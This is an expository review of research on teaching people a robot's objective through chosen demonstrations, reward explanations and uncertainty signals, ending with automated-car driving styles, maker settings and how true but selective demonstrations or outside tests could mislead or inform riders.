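Mathematics teachers sometimes put a wrong solution on the board and ask the class to find the mistake. The best wrong solutions come from pupils' real misconceptions, such as the belief that 0.34 is larger than 0.9 because it has more digits. In some studies, pupils who looked for mistakes in this way remembered the material better at a later test, even when they did no better right after the lesson.

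Narayan tried the idea on robots in a thesis dated May 2025 and posted online in August 2026. For each test, Narayan searched the 2024 study's data for the most common mistake people had made, such as cutting through the mud to reach the package because they thought the penalty for mud was smaller than the penalty for two actions. One group saw the wrong route for each test, explained what was wrong with it, then drew the right one and explained that too. A second group drew the route and explained their reasoning, and a control group only drew it. All three groups got feedback on wrong answers and saw the same fixed series of demonstrations and tests about the delivery and skateboard worlds.

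Thirty-nine people took part, and 30 of them came back 24 to 36 hours later for a second exam. Narayan had predicted that the group with wrong routes would do best on both exams, retain the most, feel that the tests had taught them the most, and find the lesson the most taxing. The data supported none of the six hypotheses:

| Difference between the three groups | p |
|---|---|
| Correct routes, first exam | 0.53 |
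| Regret, first exam | 0.70 |
| Correct routes, second exam | 0.87 |
| Regret, second exam | 0.93 |
| Change in correct routes between exams | 0.59 |
| Change in regret between exams | 0.23 |
| Rated gain in understanding from the tests | 0.25 |
| Rated mental effort | 0.35 |

The thesis's abstract nevertheless reports improved retention, based on a trend in which the control group got slightly fewer routes right on the second exam than on the first, while the other two groups got slightly more. With 12, 10 and 8 people left in the groups, a trend like this can easily arise by chance. The increases are also an odd sign of retention, because people who remember a lesson well should score about the same the next day, and nobody taught them anything new between the exams. The discussion is more careful and states that the study can't determine whether the techniques help.

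The null results don't show that the techniques fail. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, based on earlier robot studies, and perhaps 40, based on classroom studies. Some participants also typed only a few words or nonsense for their explanations, so they may hardly have done the exercise that was meant to help them.

The explanations themselves are the more useful result, because they bear on the dispute about whether people infer objectives or copy actions. Narayan collected 363 explanations from 25 people while they were still learning, and not only at the end, as Lage and colleagues had done in 2019. Two coders sorted them and agreed on 78% of the ones they both read, or 0.63 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They then classed each person by the kind of explanation that person gave most often:

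| Most frequent kind of explanation | People |
|---|---|
| Rewards, costs and trade-offs | 15 |
| The task or its instructions | 4 |
| Their own confidence or confusion | 3 |
| Earlier demonstrations | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

One participant was "testing my theory of green's value" to work out whether a detour to the recharging station (a green shape on the screen) was worthwhile. Another "simply followed the demonstration". The people who reasoned mostly about rewards tended to score best on both exams, although the one person in the "other" class beat them on some measures.

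This agrees with the grid task of 2019, but only two people in Narayan's study mostly copied, so it is very weak evidence of how well copying works. As in 2019, the causation may also be reversed, since people who have worked out the robot's trade-offs can write about them better. The thesis raises the possibility that people who think about rewards are simply better at these tasks. Having to give a reason may also have pushed people to think about rewards when they would otherwise have matched patterns. The 15 out of 25 therefore show that people can reason as the learner models assume when they are asked to explain themselves, which passengers in a car usually aren't.

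### Choosing demonstrations to fit a belief

Both AI Teacher and the 2017 car keep a fixed list of candidate objectives, which has to include the true one, and the amount of computation grows with the length of the list. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein propose a method without a list in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). From the demonstrations so far, the robot estimates the user's belief as a distribution over all possible reward functions and draws samples from it. It then scores each action a that it could show in state s as

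P(a | s, R*) / average of P(a | s, R̃) over the samples R̃

The numerator is the probability of the action under the robot's true objective, R*, and the denominator is the probability that the user currently gives it. If the robot would take an action nine times out of ten and the user expects it three times out of ten, the score is 3. If the user also expects it nine times out of ten, the score is 1. Like counterfactual selection, the method looks for behaviour that the user doesn't expect, but it also measures how unexpected the behaviour is. The robot plans a whole sequence of actions to maximise this score, so it may pass through a state that reveals little to reach one that reveals more.

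A high score doesn't guarantee that the action is typical of the robot. An action that the robot would take only one time in five, but the user expects one time in fifty, scores 10. The formula alone doesn't include the usual rule that the robot shows only optimal behaviour.

The paper only illustrates the proposal, using a simulated user in a small grid with three goals of different value. The user's estimated beliefs came closer to the true values after demonstrations chosen this way than after ordinary expert behaviour. The paper leaves a comparison with existing machine-teaching methods, and any test with people, to later work.

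### Teaching several people at once

A robot may have to explain itself to a team rather than one person. In *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*, Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues (2023) imagine volunteers and professionals building shelters after an earthquake while a robot fetches supplies. The robot has trouble with rubble and sometimes needs to recharge. The team has little time, so everybody watches the same demonstrations and takes the same tests. Some members will learn faster than others, so the robot has to decide whose beliefs the next demonstration should address.

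The robot can tailor its lessons to the team member who knows the least or the one who knows the most. It can also keep a particle filter for the whole team, representing either a "common" or a "joint" belief. The common belief covers what all the members believe, and the robot updates it by multiplying the factors from everyone's answers. The joint belief covers what at least one member believes, and the robot updates each particle with the factor from the member whose answers fit it best.

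Suppose two members answer the mud test correctly and the third drives through the mud. With the factors from the earlier example, each correct answer counts 1 for a penalty of 3 and 0.28 for a penalty of 1, while the wrong answer counts 0.57 for a penalty of 3 and 1 for a penalty of 1. If both penalties start equally likely, the common belief gives a penalty of 3 a probability of 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.28 × 0.28), or 88%. The joint belief leaves both at 50%, because each penalty perfectly fits at least one member's answer. A robot that uses the joint belief therefore keeps planning for the member who answered incorrectly, while one that uses the common belief is close to moving on.

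In *Understanding Robot Minds*, Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues (2024) compared these four strategies with teaching each person separately. They simulated 300 teams of three, made up of novices, proficient learners or a mixture. The two kinds of learner differ in how much probability the update formula puts on the side that fits a demonstration. At 0.5 a person learns nothing, and at 1 they learn exactly. From data on people, the researchers estimated values of 0.70 for novices and 0.81 for proficient learners. (With three features, the κ of 4 used above corresponds to 0.80.) In every strategy the robot stayed on a topic until all three members had learned it.

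Teaching the team together took an average of 7.7 rounds of demonstrations, tests and feedback, compared with 17.1 for teaching its three members one after another. The robot taught fewer rounds in total, but each learner sat through about two more than the average of 5.7 they would have needed alone. The teams ended up knowing about as much as the people taught separately.

Overall, the robot's choice among the four strategies did not significantly affect the number of rounds (p = 0.74) or what the team knew at the end (p = 0.16). The best choice seemed to depend on the team (p = 0.02). Teams of novices learned more when the robot followed an individual, while teams of proficient learners did better when it followed one of the team beliefs. Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that a robot should estimate how quickly its learners are learning and switch strategy accordingly.

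All of this depends on simulated learners that update their beliefs with the same kind of particle filter the robot uses to model them. Real people may not learn this way, and real teammates would talk to each other, so someone who understood the mud could explain it to the others. The 2023 paper described a planned study with human teams, which the researchers still listed as future work in 2024.

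## Showing compared with telling, and robots that are still learning, 2019 to 2026

The delivery robot's two mud demonstrations can teach people only that the penalty for entering mud is between two and four times the penalty for an action. A single sentence could give the exact ratio of three. A robot that has its weights as numbers could print them on a card, or describe in words the trade-offs it makes, and people would not have to infer them.

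### The case for telling

When a robot states its objective's weights, people have no range of possible objectives to narrow down. They also learn which features the objective contains, something the demonstration methods assume they already know.

Someone who knows the weights still has to plan by finding the possible routes and adding up their scores. In the skateboard world, this takes some algebra. For example, if the skateboard halves the penalty on every later action, from 1 to 0.5, and fetching it takes four extra actions, the detour improves the total score only when more than eight actions remain afterwards.

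Numerical weights can also mislead people when the features use different scales, as they did in the 2017 driving study. A description in words, such as "The robot will go two steps out of its way to avoid a patch of mud, but not four," avoids this problem and tells people directly what the robot will do. But people can't tell from this description that a four-step detour is worth taking to avoid two patches, which they could work out from the weights.

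Sanneman and Shah compared many such explanations in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They sorted the explanations by the kind of information given, varied the number of features in the objective, and measured people's understanding with several tests. More features meant a higher workload and poorer understanding. Direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity, but giving all or nearly all of it was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which summarise the reward instead of listing it, supported understanding better than every other kind of information except direct information. With complex objectives, abstractions were also associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

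This is the best evidence in favour of telling, though how useful telling is to a passenger depends on what the passenger has to do. Anyone can see from a list of weights which feature counts most, but predicting a merge takes a further step. Similarly, the bar charts that Septon and colleagues tested in 2022 worked better than videos for answering questions about a car's priorities, but not for predicting its next move.

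A small pilot from 2023, reported by Morris, Zhao and colleagues in *Machine Teaching of Collaborative Policies for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggested the opposite. People worked with a robot to clear toy ducks and Lego bricks off a simulated table. At each step, both partners chose an item simultaneously, and if they chose the same one, the pickup failed and the team lost a step. The rewards for each object differed between the person and the robot, so the person had to learn who should pick up what. Three groups watched demonstrations chosen by SCOT, at an easy, medium or hard level. A fourth group got a score sheet listing the rewards, which they could consult as they played.

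People who had seen the easy demonstrations came closest to the best possible team score and gave the highest ratings. Those with the score sheet were the worst at picking the team's strategy from a list. But there were only 12 participants, three per group, and Morris and colleagues report no significance tests, so one unusually quick or confused person could have determined how the groups ranked. The difficulty levels also differed in the number of demonstrations, because SCOT needed fewer when the researchers allowed more objects of each type.

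Demonstrations and direct explanations of the reward can complement each other. Lee compared the two in the 2024 thesis, and *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) examined them together. An explanation gives the reward weights, which settle whether the penalty for mud equals that of two actions or four, and a demonstration works through one case of the planning that the weights require. Lee expects the best way of teaching to depend on the domain.

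### When the robot has only a guess

A card listing the robot's weights describes the right objective only if those weights are correct. A household robot may still be learning them from its owner, and then anything it shows or states is its current guess. In this case the owner knows the objective but can't see how much of it the robot has learned. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah gave a practical reason for revealing this: a person who understands where the gaps are can teach more efficiently.

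Watching the robot practise is an uncertain way to find the gaps. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, showed 43 people videos from the beginning, middle and end of an agent's training. One agent had to clean up dirt without breaking furniture, and another had to push a block representing medication to a target. The participants made 832 statements about the agents' goals and knowledge, and about how they made decisions and learned. Some described an agent as having no goal or as acting without direction. The learner models in machine teaching assume that a robot's behaviour serves some objective well, but someone watching a half-trained robot can't assume this, and may attribute a clumsy move to ignorance, exploration or a strange objective.

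### Looking at the next bin

A robot can reveal its guess while the person is teaching by indicating what it expects them to do next. In the decluttering task of Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, a person picks up an object to put in one of three bins, and the robot looks at the bin it thinks is right. It chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(a | s, θ) b(θ)

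where b(θ) is its current belief in the weights θ and the sum runs over all the candidates. The robot turns its head faster the more confident it is.

Suppose the robot gives a probability of 60% to "objects go in the closest bin" and 40% to "objects go in the bin of the same shape". If the teacher picks up a cube that lies next to the round bin, the robot looks at the round bin, and the teacher can see that it favours the wrong rule. If the cube lies next to the square bin, both rules lead to the square bin, so the robot looks there with full confidence and the teacher can't tell which rule it favours. The teacher can therefore learn which rule the robot favours only from objects that the two rules would put in different bins.

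In the online version, 87 people taught a simulated learner two rules for sorting objects. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Some learners started with no preference among the possible rules, others started with a strong bias towards the closest bin, and a third kind could not represent shape, so it could never learn the outer-ring rule. Each person taught once without feedback and then once with it.

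Feedback made the biased learner more accurate, because teachers responded by showing it more objects from the outer ring. It didn't change the unbiased learner's accuracy, but people's estimates of how well that learner understood both rules became more accurate. With the learner that lacked shape, people also became more realistic about the outer ring (p < 0.0001), but this took them a while. They gave this learner more examples than they had without feedback, and its accuracy fell. Since everyone taught without feedback first, practice could explain some of the gains, but practice alone should have helped with all three learners.

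Huang and colleagues then repeated the task with a real robot, a two-armed PR2, and 17 students, using only the biased learner. Nobody told the students what the robot's gaze meant. Nine worked out that it showed what the robot believed, and they taught the robot better with the gaze than without it (p = 0.01). The other eight thought the robot was watching the object or nodding to acknowledge the lesson, and they got no benefit. Almost nobody noticed the changes in speed. A signal that is precise in the robot's model can fail if people don't know it is a signal, and a sentence of instruction could have fixed that here.

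### Questions that reveal what the robot has learned

Many robots learn by showing a person two trajectories and asking which is better. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) observe that people draw conclusions from these questions about what the robot has learned. Their example is a robot arm that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. It would learn most about height by asking a person to compare a trajectory close to the table with one that stays high throughout and so never stacks the dishes. A person who sees this question will think that the robot hasn't understood stacking either.

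To predict what people will conclude, the researchers summarise the robot's learning as z*, which lists the average and the spread of each feature over the trajectories that the robot considers best. A large spread means that the robot is unsure about that feature. The model person expects a question Q to resemble this summary:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the average and spread of the features in the trajectories offered. Suppose stacking error and height both run from 0 to 1, and the robot is certain the error should be 0, but its summary for height has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. If both trajectories stack correctly, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, the question matches the summary exactly and the expression equals 1. If one trajectory stacks correctly at height 0 and the other misses completely at height 1, the average error rises to 0.5 and both spreads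 become 0.5. The squared distance is then 0.54, and the expression falls to 0.58. After three such questions, the product is only 0.2.

The robot then chooses the question that maximises

I(θ*; q | Q) + λ · b(z*)

The first term is the information the robot expects to gain about the person's true weights θ* from the answer q. The second is the belief that the model person would have in the correct summary, z*, after seeing the question. With λ = 0 the robot chooses questions only to learn, and with a very large λ it chooses them only to reveal z*. Habibian and colleagues recommend starting at λ = 1. They also show that the balance shifts toward revealing by itself, because each answer leaves the robot with less to learn. Once the robot is nearly certain of the weights, its most revealing question consists of two nearly identical good trajectories, and the person's answer hardly matters.

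In simulations, a robot that chose questions only to reveal information about itself learned no faster than one that asked random questions. A robot that chose questions only to gain information revealed no more about itself to people than the random one did. On both learning and revealing, the combined rule did about as well as the better of these two approaches.

People do read questions this way. In an online survey, 50 people watched sets of three questions from a robot arm and rated how well it understood three preferences. On average, they rated it as less sure of the preferences it hadn't learned (p < 0.001). However, these questions were chosen only to reveal what the robot had learned. Two laboratory studies, with ten participants each, compared the combined rule with a robot that only sought information.

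In the first study, participants found the combined robot's questions easier, more revealing and better focused. They rated the two robots' final behaviour about the same (p = 0.23, though a sample of ten people is too small to establish that the methods are equal). The second study tested whether people knew what the robot had learned. In a sorting task, the researchers secretly stopped the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 questions from the combined robot, participants recognised that it had learned the shelf and the position on it, but not the cup. After 12 purely informative questions, they were unsure about all three. In a stacking task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. They stopped after about six with the combined robot, but with the other they answered all 12 and never felt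 confident enough to stop.

A teacher can also lose track of what a robot knows when someone else has been teaching it. If one family member shows the robot where the mug goes, another may waste the next lesson teaching it the same thing. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, let the robot correct the teacher by showing two trajectories ranked by preference, the same kind of example the teacher uses. The robot keeps an estimate of what the teacher thinks it knows, and picks the pair that rules out as much of that outdated picture as possible while staying true to its actual beliefs. This is machine teaching in which the robot, normally the learner, teaches the person about its own beliefs.

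In a study, 101 people took turns with a simulated co-teacher to teach the robot. The robot's final weights were closer to the true ones with these tailored pairs than with no statement or with a pair that simply summarised the robot's belief, but the co-teacher contributed to that result. In the participants' own rounds, tailored pairs reduced regret more than no statement did, but no more than the summary pair did.

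### Naming the uncertain feature

Some participants in Habibian and colleagues' laboratory studies didn't know which part of a question to focus on, but a robot could tell people this. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) compared telling people where to focus with showing them what the robot would do.

In one study, a robot learns from demonstrations of carrying a coffee cup across a table. People who concentrate on keeping the cup upright may pass a laptop at varying distances, and the robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or weren't paying attention to it. It therefore looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. A language model first removes features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then states which of the remaining features it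 is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations.

It also interprets those demonstrations differently. In place of one number for how carefully the person acts, the model has one for each feature:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(ξ))

A βᵢ of zero means the demonstration contains no evidence about feature i. After asking about the laptop, the robot gives the laptop a high β and the other features a low one. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

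Twelve people taught a real Franka arm by guiding it with their hands. They knew all four aims: keep the mug upright, stay low, and stay away from the laptop and from people. Each person taught in three conditions, giving three demonstrations for a robot unsure about people and three for one unsure about the laptop. The researchers scored each result by the true reward of the trajectories the robot then ranked highest, as a share of the full range of rewards.

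| What the robot did before asking | Change in score | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 |
| Carried out its current best trajectory (a rollout) | −0.016 | 28.3 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 | 25.6 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), and showing a rollout was no better than doing neither. But most of the gain came from the weighting. The robot applied the special β values only where it had named a feature, since only then was it clear what people were attending to. Without those values, the demonstrations from the naming condition also lowered the score, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.18).

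The study therefore shows that a robot can make better use of demonstrations when it knows what they are about, but not that people give much better demonstrations when they hear a feature's name. The name did change what people did. Nearly all of them reported emphasising the named feature, whereas after a rollout they often picked the wrong one. Five people preferred the naming, five the rollout and two neither. One who chose the rollout found it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start from an abstract description.

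The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), replaced the new demonstrations with questions. The robot keeps what it has learned about the features that people demonstrated well, assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero, starts afresh on the uncertain ones, and then focuses its questions on them. In simulation, this corrected starting point improved the score by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method.

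Twelve people then answered ten questions per task about simulated trajectories of the coffee arm. The study tested the questions with and without the corrected starting point, and with and without a sentence naming the uncertain feature. Both changes improved what the robot had learned after ten questions (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002). The sentence made questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose clearer (p = 0.03), and it lowered the workload. People again had no significant preference among the versions (p = 0.23). As before, the robot treats an answer as evidence about the named feature alone, so the sentence's benefit includes its effect on the robot's inference as well as on people. In both user studies, the researchers made sure that the robot named the right feature, which it can't always do by itself.

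In the simulations, naming a single feature had a drawback. When only one feature was uncertain, the robot improved quickly over the first few questions and then got worse. From the answers, it learned how people felt about the distance to the laptop but not how much that distance mattered compared with keeping the cup upright. One participant also wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. An objective consists of such comparisons, and a person who attends to one feature at a time can't supply them.

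### Teaching a robot and predicting one

Participants who saw the rollout, the robot's own choice of trajectory, often misjudged which aim it had failed to learn, even though they knew all four aims. A passenger who doesn't know the features would presumably find it harder still. This result seems to count against demonstrations, but the robot carried out its best trajectory in the scene at hand, without choosing a scene in which that trajectory would be revealing. A machine-teaching algorithm would have searched for a table on which a robot that ignored laptops would behave quite differently from one that avoided them.

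A feature's name is also much more useful to a teacher than to a passenger. The owner of the coffee robot knows how far it should stay from a laptop, so "I am uncertain about the laptop" is all they need to hear. A passenger who hears that a car's objective includes closeness to other vehicles still needs that feature's weight, or a demonstration that reveals it, to predict whether the car will merge ahead or behind.

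The measures differ in the same way. Merker and colleagues scored the objective that the robot learned, and a person can improve that score without being able to predict anything the robot does. Habibian and colleagues asked people what the robot had learned and whether it was ready to use, which is closer to a passenger's problem, but their participants didn't have to predict the robot's path in a new scene either.

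The use of words to direct attention may carry over. For people who miss the one patch of mud that distinguishes two demonstrations, a sentence such as "watch what the second patch of mud changes" might help as much as the border that Lee and colleagues suggested in 2021. The demonstration would still show how much the mud matters.

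## From the simulator to riders in automated cars, 2017 to 2026

A rider can like how an automated car drives, trust the car, or be able to predict what it will do next, and none of these guarantees the others. Someone may enjoy a smooth ride without knowing whether the car would merge ahead of a lorry or behind it. Machine-teaching researchers choose demonstrations to help people predict what a robot will do, while researchers who study riders have mostly asked about liking and trust. Car makers now offer driving styles with names such as "Spicy" and "Mad Max".

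### Liking a style

An obvious way to choose an automated car's driving style is to copy its owner's. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2017) tested whether people want this. Fifteen students drove a simulator along a 9.6-mile track. In a second session, they rode as passengers while the simulated car drove parts of the route in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers smoothed the recordings and changed the scenery so that people wouldn't recognise their own driving.

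On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012). On each of the four driving tasks, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was theirs, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own style. One participant, watching their own driving, thought the car had left more room than they would have.

The evidence is weak because the statistical tests treat about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent. Participants also rated liking and similarity in the same interview, so some may have called a ride similar to their own because they liked it.

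Their preferences also changed with the traffic situation (p = 0.010). A carmaker could meet these preferences by weighting the car's objective differently in each situation, but riders would then find it harder to learn that objective from demonstrations, because what they learned in one situation might not apply in the next.

Riders may not notice the differences between driving styles, and if they don't, they can't tell which one a car has by watching it drive. In the simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), which varied how the car positioned itself on the road, 47% of participants clearly perceived differences between the styles, 50% perceived them only partially and 3% not at all.

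### Trusting a style

Oliveira, Proctor and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style*, put 43 employees of a car manufacturer into real driverless pods in a warehouse that resembled a town centre. Each person took four rides of about four minutes, during which their pod met another at T-junctions. One group's pods slowed down and crept out at every junction, as a human driver does to see around a corner. The other group's pods either drove straight through or stopped for a pod that the rider couldn't see yet, as if the two vehicles were in radio contact.

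Trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.20), but the study had only about a 25% chance of detecting a difference of the size it observed. On a scale from 12 to 84, average trust rose over the four rides from 59 to 67 with the human-like pods and from 63 to 69 with the machine-like ones. Even so, some riders told interviewers they didn't know why the pod behaved as it did. One couldn't tell how it had detected the vehicle it stopped for.

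Riders were not asked to predict what the pod would do at the next junction. With the machine-like pods, even a rider who knew the objective perfectly could not have predicted this, because the right action depended on a vehicle behind a wall. The learner models in the 2017 driving study assume that the observer can see everything that affects the car's choice, which is not true for cars that exchange data with each other.

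In *Trust in what?* (2021), Ekman, Johansson and colleagues drove 18 people around a test track in a Volvo that seemed to drive itself. A person introduced as a technician was driving from hidden controls in the back seat, defensively in one run and aggressively in the other. Riders rated their trust in seven situations on a seven-point scale. The median was 6 for defensive driving and 5 for aggressive driving. Ratings differed significantly at a red light, at a barrier and when passing a cyclist.

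Riders described the defensive style as more predictable because the car started to brake or pull out earlier. This helps a rider anticipate the next few seconds, but the rider may still not know which manoeuvre the car would choose in other traffic.

When the car passed an oncoming vehicle on a straight road, the median was 6 for both styles. Ekman and colleagues argue that such easy situations don't test a car's limits, so riders can't learn what it can do and may come to trust it too much. They did not measure whether anyone trusted the car too much, but the pod study also suggests that trust can grow over a few uneventful rides. So a passenger on an empty highway may become more confident in the car while learning nothing about its trade-offs.

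### The settings that makers offer

Tesla's driver-assistance system has five "speed profiles", and the Model S manual describes each in one line under *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. Rivian's December 2025 announcement, *New Software*, introduces three "drive styles" for its cars.

| Maker | Setting | What the maker tells drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Sloth (default) | Drives under the speed limit |
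| Tesla | Chill | Uses slower lanes, with minimal lane changes |
| Tesla | Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Tesla | Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Tesla | Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |
| Rivian | Mild | Leaves larger gaps and changes lanes more gradually |
| Rivian | Medium | Manages cut-ins and accelerates with traffic |
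| Rivian | Spicy | Leaves smaller gaps and steers more quickly in lane changes |

Tesla made Sloth the default for new users and defined the profiles in the manual for the first time around January 2026, as Tesla North reported in *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026). The US road-safety regulator had already asked Tesla for information about Mad Max, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025).

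These descriptions mostly rank the settings, which gives riders only limited help in predicting what the car will do. In the merging example, where the weight on closeness, c, is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4, cars with a c of 0.5 or 1 merge ahead in situation A, but only a car with a c of 0.5 does so in situation B, where the gap is tighter. If a rider knows only that one setting has a lower c than another, and considers all six possible pairs of values equally likely, the probability that the car merges ahead in the lower setting rises from 1/2 to 5/6 in A. In B it rises only from 1/4 to 1/2, so the rider still can't predict better than chance whether the car will merge ahead.

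Tesla's profiles also leave out much of what determines the car's speed, which depends partly on navigation data, surrounding traffic, posted limits and past data from other Teslas. According to the news site News18a, some owners complain that Standard is too fast, that Mad Max sometimes drives below the limit, and that the profiles change between software updates. Earlier versions let drivers set a maximum speed, so they could predict at least one part of the car's behaviour without being taught. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, has called that setting an "anti-pattern".

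While the car is driving, its display shows the selected profile and highlights the objects the system is responding to. Version 15, which reached its first users in November 2026, also shows the car's planned turns and parking spots, as Nedelea describes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. This helps a driver supervise the car, but an arrow pointing to a roundabout exit doesn't show how much room the car leaves when it merges.

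The manual tells drivers "NEVER" to predict whether the car will stop at an intersection or continue through it, and warns that the car's behaviour may seem inconsistent. This advice is sensible for a driver who must be ready to take over at any moment, but it also shows how different these settings are from a lesson meant to make the car predictable.

### Driving without written weights

The car in the 2017 study had five weights that its designers wrote down. Tesla's release notes, which Faisal (2026) quotes in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*, refer to an "end-to-end driving network", and Rivian wants its end-to-end models to emulate good human driving. Such a network learns to turn sensor data into driving, and nobody can look up how much weight it gives to closeness.

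Much of the teaching method needs only the network's behaviour:

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Producing demonstrations | Running the network in a simulator |
| Showing every strategy | The network's trajectories and a list of strategies |
| Choosing examples for people who copy | Its actions and a measure of how similar situations are |
| Showing critical moments | Estimates of how good each action is, which a network that only imitates may lack |
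| Raising belief in the true objective | A fitted objective |
| Checking whether people predict correctly | The network's trajectories |
| Measuring the regret of wrong predictions | A fitted objective |

Engineers can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to fit an objective to the network's own driving. But learning from demonstrations traditionally assumes that they represent optimal driving, as Basu notes in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, and a trained network may not be optimal under any objective. In the merging example, a car merges behind in A only if c is above 1.5, and merges ahead in B only if c is below 0.75. No value of c fits a network that does both, so an exact learner who saw both merges would eliminate every candidate. A fitting algorithm that tolerates errors would still return a value for c.

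The fitted objective can also be wrong even when another would match the network well. Suppose a network merges ahead in A and behind in B, just like a car with c = 1, but its engineers had few recordings of situations like A and estimated c = 2. If they calculate the demonstration for A from the fitted objective, riders will see the car merge behind, when the real car would merge ahead.

Showing only the network's real driving avoids this but creates a subtler problem, because the algorithm now selects demonstrations that raise the learner's belief in c = 2. For the probabilistic learner with λ = 5, the real merge in A would lower that belief from 0.25 to 0.15, and the merge in B would raise it to 0.30. The algorithm therefore shows B instead of A, although only A would reveal the mistake.

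Engineers can guard against this by comparing the fitted objective's predictions with the network's driving in situations they left out of the fit. Where the two disagree, the engineers can show riders the real behaviour, whatever effect this has on the belief in the fitted weights. They would have to repeat the check after every software update that changes how the car drives.

### Misleading people with true demonstrations

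A maker could also leave A out on purpose, so that a car with c = 1 seems more cautious. An exact learner who sees only B is left with 1, 2 and 4 as equally likely values:

| | Before the lesson | After B only | After A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the true value, c = 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Average estimate of c | 1.88 | 2.33 | 1 |
| Probability given to merging ahead in A, which is what the car does | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

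The lesson raises the learner's belief in the true value, but it also makes the car look more cautious than it is. An inspector who checked only whether that belief had risen would miss the deception, which shows up as a worse prediction for A.

True demonstrations can't make an exact learner rule out the true value of c. Each merge behind sets a lower limit on c, and each merge ahead sets an upper limit. By showing only merges behind, the maker can rule out every value below the true one but none above it. How cautious the car seems then depends on which values riders considered possible at the start. If they had also considered c = 8, their average estimate after B would be 3.75. People who copy are worse off, because they will expect the car to merge behind every time.

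A suspicious rider could see through this lesson. A car with c = 2 or c = 4 also merges behind in A, so its maker would be happy to show A. Leaving A out therefore suggests that c = 1. But the rider has to know that A was available and think about why it is missing, which most viewers in the 2018 Pong study didn't seem to do.

### Who chooses the situations

A regulator could require coverage of every strategy the car uses. The maker of the car with c = 1 would then have to show it merging ahead, but could choose an enormous gap. Suppose the closeness is 0.1 for either merge, and the delay is 0.1 for merging ahead and 0.7 for merging behind. All four candidates would merge ahead there, so the maker would satisfy the rule, but the learner still couldn't distinguish c = 1, 2 and 4.

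A stricter rule would require showing the tightest gap the car accepts and the widest it refuses. In the theory of teaching, two such examples, one on either side of a threshold, are enough to teach it. Somebody would still have to write the list of strategies, and a maker could leave out an awkward one.

An outside tester who doesn't know the objective can choose the situations instead. In the merging example, situation A divides the four candidate values of c evenly, so it is a good first test whatever the true value is. If the car merges ahead, situation B then shows whether c is 0.5 or 1.

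The Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be ran a real test of this kind on Tesla's system around Brussels. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* that the car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones. It also repeatedly tried to overtake on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to pass cyclists. Elsewhere, it was often courteous to pedestrians and cyclists, according to Landymore (2026) in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*. Videos showing only the courteous moments would have been accurate but would have given a very different impression.

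Such tests can mislead people about a car's objective. The system displayed the wrong speed limit in 90% of the zones and in all six of the cycle streets. An observer who assumes that the car knows the rules and acts on its objective would conclude that it puts little weight on cyclists, but it may have failed to recognise the street. A wrong limit also makes a setting like Sloth harder to interpret, since "under the speed limit" is little help if the car uses a different limit from the one on the sign. A group that tests mainly on slow streets can also make a car look worse than it is overall, just as a maker can make it look better.

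Riders could also choose situations themselves in a simulator, as the users of AI Teacher did in 2022. But riders who copy may never ask for A after seeing B, so a tester could give riders a list of situations to try. The tester would also have to check that the simulator runs the same software as the car.
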